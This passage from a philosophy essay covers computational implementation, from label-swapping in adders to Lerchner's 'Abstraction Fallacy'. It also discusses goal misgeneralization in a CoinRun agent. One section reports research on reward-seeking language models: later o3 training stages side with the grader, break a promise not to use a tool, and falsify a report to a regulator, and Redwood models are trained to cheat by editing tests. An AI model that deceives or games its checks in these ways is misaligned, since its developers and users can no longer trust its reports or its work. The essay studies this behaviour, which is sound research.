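|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | low | low | 0 ones: write 0, carry 0 | 3 ones: write 1, carry 1 |
| 1 | high | low | 1 one: write 1, carry 0 | 2 ones: write 0, carry 1 |
| 2 | low | high | 2 ones: write 0, carry 1 | 1 one: write 1, carry 0 |
| 3 | high | high | 3 ones: write 1, carry 1 | 0 ones: write 0, carry 0 |

Every entry in the last two columns is correct addition. Someone who found the device and guessed the labels the wrong way round would still be right that it adds.

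The eight-bit adder that turned 200 and 100 into 44, however, stops adding correctly when every label is swapped. Its inputs become 55 and 155, which add up to 210, but its output becomes 211. The relabelled machine always gives one more than the sum (starting again from 0 after 255), because nothing ever carries into its rightmost column. That is equivalent to a permanent carry of 0 on the usual labels, which becomes a permanent carry of 1 when they are swapped. If the engineers had given the machine an input wire for that carry and an output wire for the ninth digit, it would still add correctly with the labels swapped.

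The full adder is unusual in computing the same function after the swap. To do so, a device must give opposite outputs for opposite inputs, so half the rows of its table determine the other half. No two-input gate whose output depends on both inputs does this. With three inputs and one output, 16 of the 256 possible tables meet this condition, and with five inputs only one in 65,536 does. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf say in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* that the dynamics of a physical system do not determine which function it computes "except in special cases". The full adder seems to be such a case, at least if swapping all the labels is the only change we allow.

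Even here, the swap changes the name of each of the five gates in the usual full adder. Under the usual labels, the circuit carries a one if both digits in the column are 1, or if exactly one of them is 1 and a one comes in from the right. Under the swapped labels, the same gates carry a one if at least one digit is 1 and either the two digits are the same or a one comes in. These rules always give the same result, but they are different methods. So the circuit may compute the same thing under both sets of labels, but in a different way under each.

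### Changing the groups

The way we divide up a mechanism's physical states can change the computation, as can the names we give those states. Ma and Kanai treat these two choices as separate tiers of a three-tier scheme. *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (Shagrir 2018) discusses a device with three stable levels instead of two. The device puts out a low voltage if both inputs are low, a high voltage if both are high, and a middle voltage otherwise.

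Suppose we want to describe this device with only 0s and 1s. Low voltage is always 0 and high voltage is always 1, so we aren't swapping labels, but we have to group the middle voltage with one or the other.

| Inputs, in either order | Output | Middle counts as 0 | Middle counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
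| low, high | middle | 0, 1 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

Every row fits AND if middle counts as 0, while counting it as 1 makes every row fit OR. Both descriptions are true of the device for all possible inputs, so Chalmers's requirement about what would have happened otherwise excludes neither.

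We can't group the voltages however we like. If we put low and high together as 0 and called middle 1, two low inputs would give 0, but one low and one high input would give 1. The inputs would be 0 and 0 in both cases, so no rule would link inputs to outputs. The device supports two of the three ways to sort three levels into two groups.

### Content, structure or both at once

Shagrir thinks that which computation a system performs depends on what its states represent. He accepts that the three-level device implements both automata, and that we can say so without mentioning what anything means. But when we say what a system computes, and count another system as performing the same computation, we usually have one of the automata in mind. He argues that since the device's structure doesn't favour either, something outside that structure must, and he thinks meaning is the best candidate.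 Sprevak has also defended the view that computation essentially involves representation.

Suppose the device belongs to a committee of two, and each member's switch gives a low voltage for a vote against, a middle voltage for an abstention and a high voltage for a vote in favour. To find out whether both members voted in favour, we count an abstention as 0, and the device computes AND. To find out whether at least one did not vote against, we count an abstention as 1, and the device computes OR.

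What a mechanism is connected to may settle which computation it performs, as Piccinini and others have suggested, without any appeal to what the voltages represent. For example, if the output wire leads to a lamp that lights only at the high voltage, the rest of the machine responds to middle and low in the same way. Shagrir replies that such connections do not remove every indeterminacy, because whatever the output affects may itself respond in three or more ways. If someone adds a second lamp that lights at both middle and high, the first lamp's response fits AND and the second's fits OR. Shagrir allows that if a system's internal states have no content at all, which computation it performs is "truly" indeterminate.

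The semantic answer is circular if we also hope to explain meaning by computation. If a brain's states mean what they do because of the computation it performs, we cannot also say that it performs that computation because of what its states mean. The dispute over the frog's signal also showed that content is no easier to determine than computation, though a rough idea of the content might be enough to decide how to group the voltages.

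Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo think that the computation is the single structure underlying both descriptions. For the two-level gate, that structure is the table of voltages, and "AND" and "OR" are names for it. For the three-level device, it is a rule with three values, which we simplify when we describe it with two. This view fits what we can learn by testing the device, and it doesn't require anyone to interpret the voltages.

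Shagrir objects that this move might undermine the notion of computational equivalence, by which we count different machines as performing the same computation. Suppose an engineer replaces the committee's device with an ordinary two-level AND gate and simpler switches, and keeps the lamp that lights when both members are in favour. She would say that the new part does the same job. But the new part follows a rule with two values and the old one a rule with three, so on the structural view they perform different computations. Coelho Mollo distinguishes a functional level of description from an implementational one, so he might say that the parts differ only in how they do the job. But then something has to determine which differences belong to which level, and the lamp seems to determine this for these two parts.

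A third answer is that the device really performs both computations. The computer scientist Joshua Bongard and the biologist Michael Levin use "polycomputing" for cases in which one piece of material computes several things at once. In research Bongard took part in, vibrations carry the inputs through a packed bed of grains. A single grain can give the results of two logical operations at the same time, one at each of two frequencies. Fresco and colleagues think that indeterminacy gives some support to the idea that a single neural structure performs several cognitive functions.

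The grain is an easier case than the voltages because its two results can vary separately. An engineer could measure the vibration at one frequency without knowing the result at the other. With the three-level device, anyone who knows the output voltage knows both the AND and the OR. This is no reason to deny that the device computes both, but it means the second computation adds no physical fact to the first.

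All three answers are compatible with the same table of voltages. They differ over what to call "the" computation, which hardly matters to an engineer. It matters more to a computational functionalist, who has to say whether a brain that supports two descriptions counts as performing one computation or both.

### Fitting algorithms to neural networks

Artificial neural networks let researchers study a similar question by experiment. Geiger and colleagues used interventions to show that a small hand-built network implements a circuit, with pairs of units standing for the gates. Training seldom produces such a clear match between units and gates. In a trained network that performs the same task with more complicated inputs, they could not find separate groups of units for the gates. They found the gates only after rotating the network's state, which means treating certain weighted mixtures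 of units, rather than individual units, as the parts. This mapping is linear, the kind most researchers use, but the definition of implementation by intervention does not require it to be.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, investigated what happens if researchers allow any mapping at all, provided no two states of the network map to the same place. They proved that, on five assumptions, a network that performs a task implements every algorithm for that task:

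1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends.
2. Different inputs always leave every layer of the network in different states.
3. From every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answers.

Because each input leaves its own trace, a mapping can in principle recover the input from the network's state and then assign whatever value the algorithm requires at that step. If an intervention changes that value, the mapping can select a network state that leads to the required output, since one always exists. The second assumption plays much the same role as the record of past inputs in Chalmers's lazy machine.

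A proof that such mappings exist doesn't show that anyone could find them, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn them. They ran a network on one input and saved the part of its state that, according to the mapping, held some value in the algorithm. Then they ran the network on another input, replaced the corresponding part of its state with the saved one halfway through, and checked whether the output matched the algorithm's output after the same substitution. The score was the proportion of swaps for which the outputs matched. For the more powerful mappings, they used another neural network, whose steps can be run backwards, and trained it to raise the score.

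One task was to decide whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The network had three layers of sixteen units and was more than 99 per cent accurate. With linear mappings, the algorithm that compares the items in each pair separately matched the first two layers much better than the third, which suggested that the network makes these comparisons early on. With the more powerful mappings, the algorithm matched every layer almost perfectly. It even matched an untrained network with random connections over 80 per cent of the time, where guessing would give about 50.

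They also tested four language models, the largest with 410 million adjustable numbers. In the task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second, then picks the other person. Only the two largest models learned the task, but the powerful mappings matched the algorithm perfectly to all four models before they had any training.

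The most telling experiment has a known answer. The task was to say whether the middle one of three pairs matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. There are two ways to do it:

- Method A checks whether the left and middle pairs both match, then whether the middle and right pairs both match, and says yes if either check succeeds.
- Method B checks whether the middle pair matches, then whether at least one of the outer pairs does, and says yes if both checks succeed.

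Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use method A in its second layer and another to use method B in its own second layer, then tested each network for both methods.

| Network trained to use | Mapping | Score for method A | Score for method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | linear | about 100% | about 75% |
| Method A | powerful | near 100% | near 100% |
| Method B | linear | about 65% | about 100% |
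| Method B | powerful | about 100% | about 100% |

The linear mappings picked out the method that the researchers had put in, and the powerful ones could not tell the two apart.

If researchers use only linear mappings, they may miss an algorithm that the network really uses. A network's own operations are not linear, and there is good evidence that some networks store information nonlinearly. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. But if researchers allow any mapping, they will find every algorithm they look for. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a mapping's simplicity against its accuracy.

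Copeland objected that the WordStar wall's computing took place elsewhere, and his objection seems to apply to the untrained networks too. The mapping is itself a network, trained on a million swaps, each labelled with the correct answer. When an untrained language model appears to follow an algorithm about gifts, the most likely explanation is that the mapping has learned the algorithm.

### Which mappings explain anything

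Geiger and colleagues accept the proof. They are inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some mapping between them passes the test of intervention, because such a mapping shows how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every algorithm a network implements in this sense explains what the network does.

They describe a circuit that passes the test without seeming to use the algorithm. Their earlier circuit compared the first two inputs, compared the other two, and then compared the results. In the new one, a single gate computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. A second gate compares the first two inputs, but its output isn't connected to anything. No gate compares the other two inputs, yet we can recover the result of that comparison by checking whether the two gates' outputs match.

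Suppose the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 0. The idle gate gives 0, because the first two inputs differ, and the main gate gives 1, because both pairs are unequal. In the old circuit, forcing the first comparison to 1 changes the final output to 0. In the new one, forcing the idle gate to 1 changes nothing, because the main gate does not depend on it. Getting the same effect requires replacing the main gate with one that depends only on the last two inputs. Geiger and colleagues count this replacement as an intervention too, and if such interventions are allowed, the new circuit implements the old algorithm. Many people would say that we have rebuilt the circuit. Geiger and colleagues understand the reluctance to say that it "really" follows the algorithm, and they attribute that reluctance to our ideas about good explanation.

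Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation of an ability should help us predict what happens in new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes are alike in the same way as two faces are. If she does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we would expect her to manage with arrows in place of faces, as long as she can tell up from down. A mapping that fits only the shapes and faces we have already shown her gives us no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite a study of language models by Huang and colleagues (2025), in which linear mappings helped predict how models would perform on unfamiliar versions of a task. For example, a model that can check whether a price lies between two numbers might be given prices in Turkish lira.

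One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. The main tests with Juana and Kristi used new sentences but kept names from training. When the researchers used new names as well, the match with the untrained model collapsed. With the trained model, the powerful mapping still scored perfectly and the linear one fairly well. A stricter test can therefore distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that has not, even when the mapping is powerful.

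Geiger and colleagues also say that the mappings proved strikingly hard to learn, which is true for only one of the algorithms. That algorithm requires part of the network to hold a copy of the first item, and no mapping scored much above 50 per cent for it. When Sutter and colleagues trained the powerful mapping on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99 per cent on those examples, which suggests that it had memorised them. For the other algorithms, the powerful mappings also passed on examples they had not been trained on, so difficulty of learning rules out too few algorithms.

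On this account, our interests affect which algorithm we cite, because we decide what we want to predict, but they don't affect whether a mapping that worked for Juana and Kristi will work for two new names. The test therefore works well for excluding mappings that do the computing themselves. It can't be used to decide between AND and OR, because both readings of the three-level device correctly predict its behaviour for every possible pair of inputs. Both accounts of how the full adder carries a one also predict its behaviour correctly, so the test can't be used to decide between them either.

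## Can training give a neural network a purpose of its own?

Researchers have to search trained networks for algorithms because nobody wrote the algorithms. Engineers decide what they want from a network and choose a training signal, which is the feedback that scores its attempts. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's connections until the scores improve. If the finished network does something unexpected, there are at least four standards by which we could call it right or wrong:

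1. the designers' intention, meaning what they hoped to get
2. the training signal, meaning what actually earned a good score
3. the user's request, which may come from someone the designers never met
4. whatever the network itself has come to pursue

When a chatbot correctly names the capital of France, all four may agree. We have to choose between them only when they disagree.

### The coin at the end of the level

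In 2022 Langosco and colleagues described a network that had learned to play CoinRun, a simple video game. They trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and gets a numerical reward when it does well. This agent got its reward for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ran to the end of the level anyway.

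| Standard | Did the agent succeed? |
|---|---|
| Designers' intention: get the coin | No |
| Training signal: reward for the coin | No |
| User's request | There was no user, but yes if someone had asked to see the whole level |
| What the agent pursued: apparently, the end of the level | Yes |

The second row is less certain than it looks. The researchers' rule rewarded the agent for getting the coin, but the rule affected the network only through the rewards it produced. A rule that rewarded the agent for reaching the end of the level would have produced the same rewards at the same moments. The researchers wrote the rule in terms of the coin because they wanted the agent to get it, so if we rely on their wording, we are partly relying on their intention again.

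The last row is uncertain too. The agent may have been heading for the end of the level or just running to the right, and we could find out only by testing it on a level that ends on the left. The agent must also be able to fail the fourth standard, or the standard would only describe what the agent does. If the agent got stuck halfway and kept trying other routes to the end, we would have some reason to say that it was failing at something.

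Some trained networks pursue no goal. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) compares two systems, AlexNet and DQN. AlexNet sorts pictures into a thousand categories. After each picture, the training procedure supplies the correct label and adjusts the network. AlexNet's answer has no effect on which picture comes next. DQN plays Atari games. It receives the screen image and the score, but not the correct move. It has to learn that a move that scores nothing now may lead to a position where it can score later.

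DQN does this by estimating how many points will eventually follow from each possible move. After making a move, it corrects its estimate by a fraction of this amount:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the old estimate for making move a in position s, R is the immediate reward, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best move in the new position. The number γ makes later points count for less. Suppose the old estimate is 4, the move scores nothing, and the best next move has an estimate of 10. If γ is 0.9, the result is 0 + 9 − 4 = 5, so DQN raises its estimate for the move even though it earned no points.

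Butlin concludes that systems like DQN have goals because they learn to do things for the sake of their consequences. AlexNet has only a function, as a heart does. By this test the CoinRun agent can have a goal, but we can't use it to determine whether the goal is the coin or the end of the level.

### Training as selection

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply the selected-effects theory, which bases functions on past selection, to large language models, the networks behind chatbots. They ask whether a model trained only on text can have internal states that are about the world, regardless of how anyone interprets them.

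They set two conditions. First, the state must carry information about something in the world. It can do so indirectly, through text written by people who have dealt with the world, just as most of us know about enriched uranium only from what others have said. Second, training must have favoured the state because it carried that information. This gives the state something it is supposed to do.

Their clearest case is fine-tuning, the further training in which a chatbot's makers reward it for being helpful, harmless and accurate. Suppose a state inside the model tracks which country a city is in, and fine-tuning preserved that state because it led to true answers. The state's function is then to track the country, so if it leads the model to place Geneva in France, it has misrepresented Geneva. The state can have this function even if the model is unreliable, just as a heart that pumps badly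 still has the function of pumping.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Researchers trained one network only to predict moves in written records of Othello games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It developed internal states that tracked which squares each player held. When Nanda and colleagues changed the state for one square from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. The network seems to have acquired these board-tracking states because they helped it predict the next move.

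Training usually adjusts a single network over and over, whereas natural selection works on a population in which some animals leave more offspring than others. This difference may not matter much, because many defenders of selected effects also accept learning from feedback as a source of functions. A habit learned this way persists because it worked, much as an organ does under natural selection.

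Another objection came from Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the summary that Coelho Mollo and Millière wrote for the Brains Blog. He pointed out that engineers also tune ordinary industrial controllers until they work well, and that people judge the success in both cases. But farmers also judged which sheepdogs to breed from. On the selected-effects theory, what a trait is for depends on what in fact led the farmers to keep dogs with that trait, not on how anyone now interprets it. A farmer who wanted gentle dogs but always chose the quiet ones would have selected for quietness. Similarly, designers can choose a training signal that sets a standard different from the one they intended.

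The exact standard is harder to identify. A person who scores a chatbot's answers can reward only what looks true to her. If she misses some mistakes, training favours states that lead to convincing answers, true or not. Philosophers had the same trouble with the frog that snaps at pellets, because the signal in its eye contributed to its survival through several steps. During training in CoinRun, running to the end of the level brought the agent to the coin, which earned the reward. Following Millikan's reasoning about the frog, one could say that running to the end was for getting the coin, so this behaviour failed when the coin was elsewhere. Following Neander's, one could say that the network never became sensitive to coins, so it worked correctly in an unusual level.

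Coelho Mollo and Millière also discuss a version of Swampman. Engineers give a new model random starting values, which by coincidence exactly match those of a fully trained model. The two models would answer every question the same way, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think that nothing would make the untrained model's answers successes or failures. Even brief training would start to supply a standard for judging them. An ordinary copy of a trained model presumably already has such a standard, because its values came from the original's training.

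People who used the lucky model would still complain when it gave them false answers, because they would hold it to a standard whatever its history.

### Purposes that come from people

That complaint fits the view in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) that AI systems have "deployment functions". On this view, a system's functions are whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. If a company offers a chatbot for answering factual questions, then answering them is one of its functions, even if its makers trained it only to predict text. The lucky model would have a function as soon as somebody used it for something.

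The philosopher C. Hurshman argued in 2024 that this kind of function cannot extend to the parts of a trained network, because the engineers have no beliefs about what the parts do. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, so the plates have the function of helping it last. In the same way, the function of a part of a network can be whatever it contributes to the job people give the network.

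This is a plausible account of the parts, but it doesn't resolve cases where people want different things. If a swindler tries to use a chatbot to write fraudulent letters and it refuses, it fails to do what he wants but does what its designers intended. A similar difficulty arose with the Pentium's designers and customers.

The sceptic whom Berkich describes holds a stronger view, that a machine has no purposes beyond those in its design specification. Baker assumes something similar when she argues that computers cannot act. She thinks a machine can only apply rules to information that a programmer has supplied.

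Berkich compares this picture of machines to a wind-up toy car with a set of plastic disks. Notches in the disk determine when the wheels turn, so whoever cuts the notches decides the route. He replies that many machines are more like a car that cuts its own notches when it detects an obstacle, or changes them according to whether it is getting closer to a goal. Mission control told the Mars rovers *Spirit* and *Opportunity* where to go, but the rovers mapped the ground and chose their own routes. Programmers can also let programs evolve, by making random changes and keeping the versions that do best. They may end up with a working program that they don't understand, and Berkich says that such a program, strictly speaking, has no programmer.

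These examples show that a machine can act on information that no programmer had, but not that it has a standard of its own, because somebody chose the toy car's goal and the rovers' destination. Mays had made the same objection to Turing.

The CoinRun agent is a better example for Berkich, since nobody wanted it to run past the coin to the end of the level. A sceptic can call this a defect in a machine for collecting coins, and by the designers' standard it was, but that doesn't help anyone predict where the agent will go next. We predict better if we treat the agent as heading for the end of the level, and Dennett would take that as a good reason to say that reaching the end is its goal. So a machine's official purpose may come from its makers, but the machine can also pursue something none of them intended.

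Bishop and Nasuto would deny that this makes the goal a norm for the agent. They base an organism's standards on its stake in staying alive, and the CoinRun agent has nothing at stake. The people who run the computer pay for its electricity whether or not the agent reaches the coin. Training alters a network that scores badly, but the network doesn't have to do anything to stay intact.

This is a strong reason to doubt that success matters to the agent, but a weaker reason to deny that the agent is supposed to do anything. On the selected-effects theory, a history of selection is enough to give the agent something it is supposed to do, as it is for the salmon's sperm. The dispute is partly over what we mean by a purpose "of its own". Training can produce a goal that nobody intended, but it does not follow that the network is worse off if it fails to achieve that goal.

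### Models that side with the grader

Developers of language models often use an automatic grader to score the models' work during reinforcement learning. A model might learn to do either what the developers want or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two are hard to tell apart while the grader rewards what the developers want, just as nobody could tell whether the CoinRun agent had learned to reach the coin or the end of the level while the coin was always at the end.

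Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believed about the grader and observed whether its behaviour changed too:

1. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, about a world in which the grader prefers one style of computer code and the users prefer the opposite.
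2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the code.

The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. If each copy used the marks it had learned that the grader liked, the model was favoring the grader's preference. The documents described only what people and graders wanted, never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. Højmark and colleagues left the preferences out of the instructions for each task because a model might disbelieve them or guess that it was being tested. They also found that the documents had to describe two conflicting preferences, because when they described only one, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

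To check the method, they trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In most cases, the method correctly identified whom the version had been trained to please. But the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then tested four stages from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. On average over fourteen sets of programming tasks, the later stages sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented European law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the results changed little from stage to stage. The increase was clear on short programming problems, but the results were mixed on some other tasks.

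In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using it. The researchers trained some copies of the model to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others to believe the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

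| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the model's odds of breaking its promise at the early stage and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late stage. The late model was already breaking its promise at close to the higher rate before it learned anything from the documents. The difference was similar in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report to a regulator.

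Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests that checked their work. On one of the style choices, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 and 15 points.

These results are good evidence about what guides the models, because when the researchers changed a model's belief, its behaviour changed too. The rise during training is less certain to generalise, since it comes from one run of one model. The comparison also covers only the authorities the researchers chose, and another, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might have more influence than the grader.

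The late model's own standard differed from the training signal because the researchers had deliberately given it false beliefs about the grader. A copy that used single quotation marks to please the grader was following what it believed the training signal to be, but the real signal gave no extra reward for them. So the second and fourth standards can differ even in a model that is trying to get a high score.

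Højmark and colleagues call the broken promises a clear alignment failure, meaning that the model did what it believed the grader rewarded instead of what its developers intended. Someone who thinks that training determines a model's purpose could argue that the late model was working correctly, if training had favoured finishing tasks regardless of the consequences. Kripke said that we have to specify what a thing is malfunctioning as, and the late model failed as an honest assistant but not as a device for finishing tasks.

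We cannot tell from the percentages which of these the model is supposed to be. If an auditor finds that a salesman recommends whatever earns him the largest commission, she has learned what guides him, but not that commission is the right standard for his advice. His customers and his employer can still judge him by other standards. Similarly, OpenAI can accept that o3 was following the grader and treat that as a reason to change the model.

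## Does observer-relativity show that computation cannot make a mind?

OpenAI can decide what it wants from a model, but it can't decide whether the model is in pain. If Searle is right that computation depends on an observer, this seems to rule out an entire theory of the mind:

1. Whether something is conscious does not depend on an observer.
2. Which computation it performs does depend on an observer.
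3. So performing a computation cannot be what makes it conscious.

We could argue the same way about money. A banknote is money only because people treat it as money, but it would burn whatever they thought, so being money cannot make it burn. Most functionalists accept the first step. The second is harder to judge, because "which computation" might refer to the names we give a machine's states, how we group them, or what causes what inside the machine.

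### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner gives a detailed version of the argument in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, which appeared in March 2026. He starts from the usual account of implementation, in which a mapping connects a machine's physical states to the states of a computation, and asks where the mapping and the computational states come from. His answer has five steps:

1. The voltages in a machine vary continuously, and physics does not supply a finite set of symbols for them.
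2. A computation needs a finite set of symbols, so someone has to treat a whole range of voltages as one symbol. He calls this "alphabetization", and the agent who does it the mapmaker.
3. The symbols stand for concepts, such as red. An agent forms that concept by having many experiences of red and extracting what they have in common.
4. So there can be no computation without an agent who already has experiences.
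5. So computation cannot be what produces experience.

He thinks physics gives rise to consciousness, conscious agents form concepts, and computation comes last, when those agents assign symbols to their concepts. In his view, functionalists get the order wrong when they say that physics gives rise to computation and computation to consciousness.

Lerchner accepts that a transistor can settle at 5 volts on its own. He calls this discretization and counts it as a physical fact, but says that it takes a mapmaker to treat the 5 volts as a "1". He also points out that a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event that the computation leaves out, because the mapmaker treats both voltages as the same symbol. He infers that the course of a computation depends on the mapmaker's rules and not on the physics. But engineers can ignore the rise only if the next gate responds to both voltages in the same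 way. If that gate opened at 2.05 volts, the rise would open it whatever rules the engineers had chosen.

His best-known example is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. With one key we can read the series as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, and with another as share prices. The symphony's first four notes are enough to show how this works:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
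| Voltage | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Read as notes | G | G | G | E flat |
| Read as share prices | £50 | £50 | £50 | £10 |

The voltages don't favour music over finance, but the two readings share a pattern in which the same item occurs three times and is followed by a lower one. A functionalist who thinks a pattern of causes makes a mind can leave open what the pattern is about.

Lerchner adds that we could read the same series as the melody played backwards, but we can't do that with these four voltages if we stick to one key. The first three voltages are the same, while the backwards melody starts with one note followed by three of another. We would need to change the key partway through, or use a device whose total state is different at every step, like the rock in Putnam's proof.

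### Simulated photosynthesis and simulated addition

Lerchner distinguishes simulating a process from instantiating it, which means reproducing the physical process itself. A graphics chip can simulate photosynthesis in great detail without making any glucose. A mechanical heart pumps blood but does not release the hormones that a natural heart does, and Lerchner says patients often suffer subtle deficits as a result.

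Lerchner uses the same point against a thought experiment by Chalmers. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that send the same signals. She behaves just as before, and Chalmers finds it implausible that her experience would gradually fade while she kept insisting that nothing had changed. Lerchner answers that the chips copy only the signals and leave out the living processes on which experience depends. If he is right about what experience depends on, this explains why hers might disappear. But it doesn't remove the oddity Chalmers noticed, because halfway through the operation she would be badly wrong about her own experience and have no way of noticing.

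Glucose may also be the wrong comparison. A computer that simulates an adding machine gives you the sum. Ma and Kanai say making glucose requires particular chemistry, whereas consciousness may or may not require it, depending on the level at which the relevant property exists. In their paper on simulation, Kanai and Ma conclude that calling something a simulation does not show that it lacks consciousness. To show that, their opponents have to identify something consciousness needs and the simulation lacks.

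Lerchner does offer a candidate, the power to cause things. He thinks the meaning of a symbol has no effects, because a logic gate switches when a voltage crosses a threshold and not because anything hurts. But a neuron also fires because a voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner can reply that pain in a brain is the physical activity, and so has that activity's effects. A functionalist who thinks pain is a certain organisation of physical activity can say the same about a chip.

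### Lerchner's answers to his critics

If every computation needs a mapmaker, who makes the map inside a brain? Lerchner answers that the whole organism does, rather than a little man reading signals. The organism doesn't choose how to divide up its surroundings, because its metabolism already makes it respond to continuous changes in discrete ways. This avoids the regress that Searle described. But if a body can divide continuous physics into discrete states without assigning symbols to them, it is unclear why a circuit can't. Lerchner would say that the body has experiences and the circuit doesn't, but that assumes what he set out to show.

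A LessWrong post, *computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, raises a related objection, that the mapmaker could be one more layer of processing in the brain. It also quotes another critic, Alex Bogdan, who thinks Lerchner "risks deciding the issue by definition" by making consciousness a requirement for having concepts. That requirement seems to be the weakest part of Lerchner's argument. Lerchner considers a program that sorts pictures into groups without human labels, and says that its group of red things is only a dense region in a mathematical space, because the program has never experienced red. That may be a good account of what people mean by "red", but it doesn't follow that a machine needs such a concept to go through the steps of a computation.

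Some functionalists reply that consciousness could emerge from a complicated enough computation, as wetness emerges from many water molecules. Lerchner answers that wetness results from what the molecules physically do, whereas a description does not become the thing it describes by getting more complicated. That is true of descriptions, but functionalists think consciousness emerges from what the machine's parts do, so the answer will convince only someone who already agrees that a computation is just a description.

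Others think a body would help. In a robot, a sensor turns heat into a voltage, a converter turns the voltage into a number, a program works on the number, and motors turn the result into movement. Lerchner accepts that this connects the robot's symbols to things in the world. But he compares the robot to a weather model that receives live data from instruments, which still isn't weather. The program works only on numbers, and engineers decided how the converter should produce them. He says the same of neural networks, because computers store their values as numbers from a finite set. Even on a chip with continuously varying charges, he argues, somebody has to pick out a state as the output.

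In a robot, though, the motor does some of this picking out. The LessWrong post describes a gripper that closes when it receives an electrical signal. Lerchner agrees that the voltage closes the gripper, so the example doesn't refute what he says about causes, but it does show that the rest of the machine can respond to one range of voltages and not another when nobody is reading them.

Lerchner allows that nonliving things could be conscious. If experience depends on certain physical processes, an engineer might reproduce those processes in another material. The machine would be conscious because of its physical makeup, not its program. He doesn't specify the processes and thinks he doesn't need to, since he has already ruled out computation. He infers that highly capable AI will be a tool without feelings, however closely it imitates us.

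He also argues that if a robot's chip were conscious, it would have to be conscious whichever program it ran, because only the chip's material can cause anything. But changing the program changes where the currents flow. If certain physical processes are enough for consciousness, whether they occur in a chip could depend on its program.

Even if computation is not enough for consciousness, it could still be part of what makes something conscious. Bishop and Nasuto discuss an analogy from Ron Chrisley. Driving a McLaren is not enough to win a Grand Prix, because you also need skill and a good pit crew, but McLarens do win. Bishop and Nasuto reply that the car wins the race, not the word "McLaren". In their view, "computation" is likewise only a label for physical processes, and all the effects come from those processes.

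### Dancing with Pixies

Bishop also argues against computational functionalism by supposing that it is true and deriving an absurd result. He calls this argument "Dancing with Pixies", after the countless little minds that would then exist in ordinary objects. It relies on Putnam's proof that a rock goes through the states of any automaton without inputs:

1. Suppose that a robot is conscious for ten seconds because of the program it is running.
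2. During those ten seconds it receives one particular series of inputs, so the program goes through one particular series of states.
3. By Putnam's method, we can find the same series of states in a rock.
4. So if performing the computation is enough, the rock has the robot's experience.

The same would be true of other experiences and other objects. Bishop and Nasuto mention clouds, rivers and the economy. Putnam's proof does not cover automata with inputs, but Bishop avoids this problem by considering a period that is already over, so the inputs can no longer vary.

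Chalmers would say that the rock did not perform the computation, because it would not have gone through the right states if the inputs had been different. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop answers by altering the robot. Suppose we know in advance which inputs it will receive, and we remove from its program, one by one, the branches it will not use. This leaves it with a fixed series of steps, and it would respond to different inputs no better than the rock. Yet during those ten seconds it does everything it would have done anyway. If its experience has gone, then at some point removing an instruction it was never going to use must have affected how it felt.

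A functionalist can answer that removing the unused branches also changes what causes the robot's next step. The camera's signal helped to cause that step in the original robot, but the altered robot would have taken the same step whatever the camera sent, so the signal no longer causes it.

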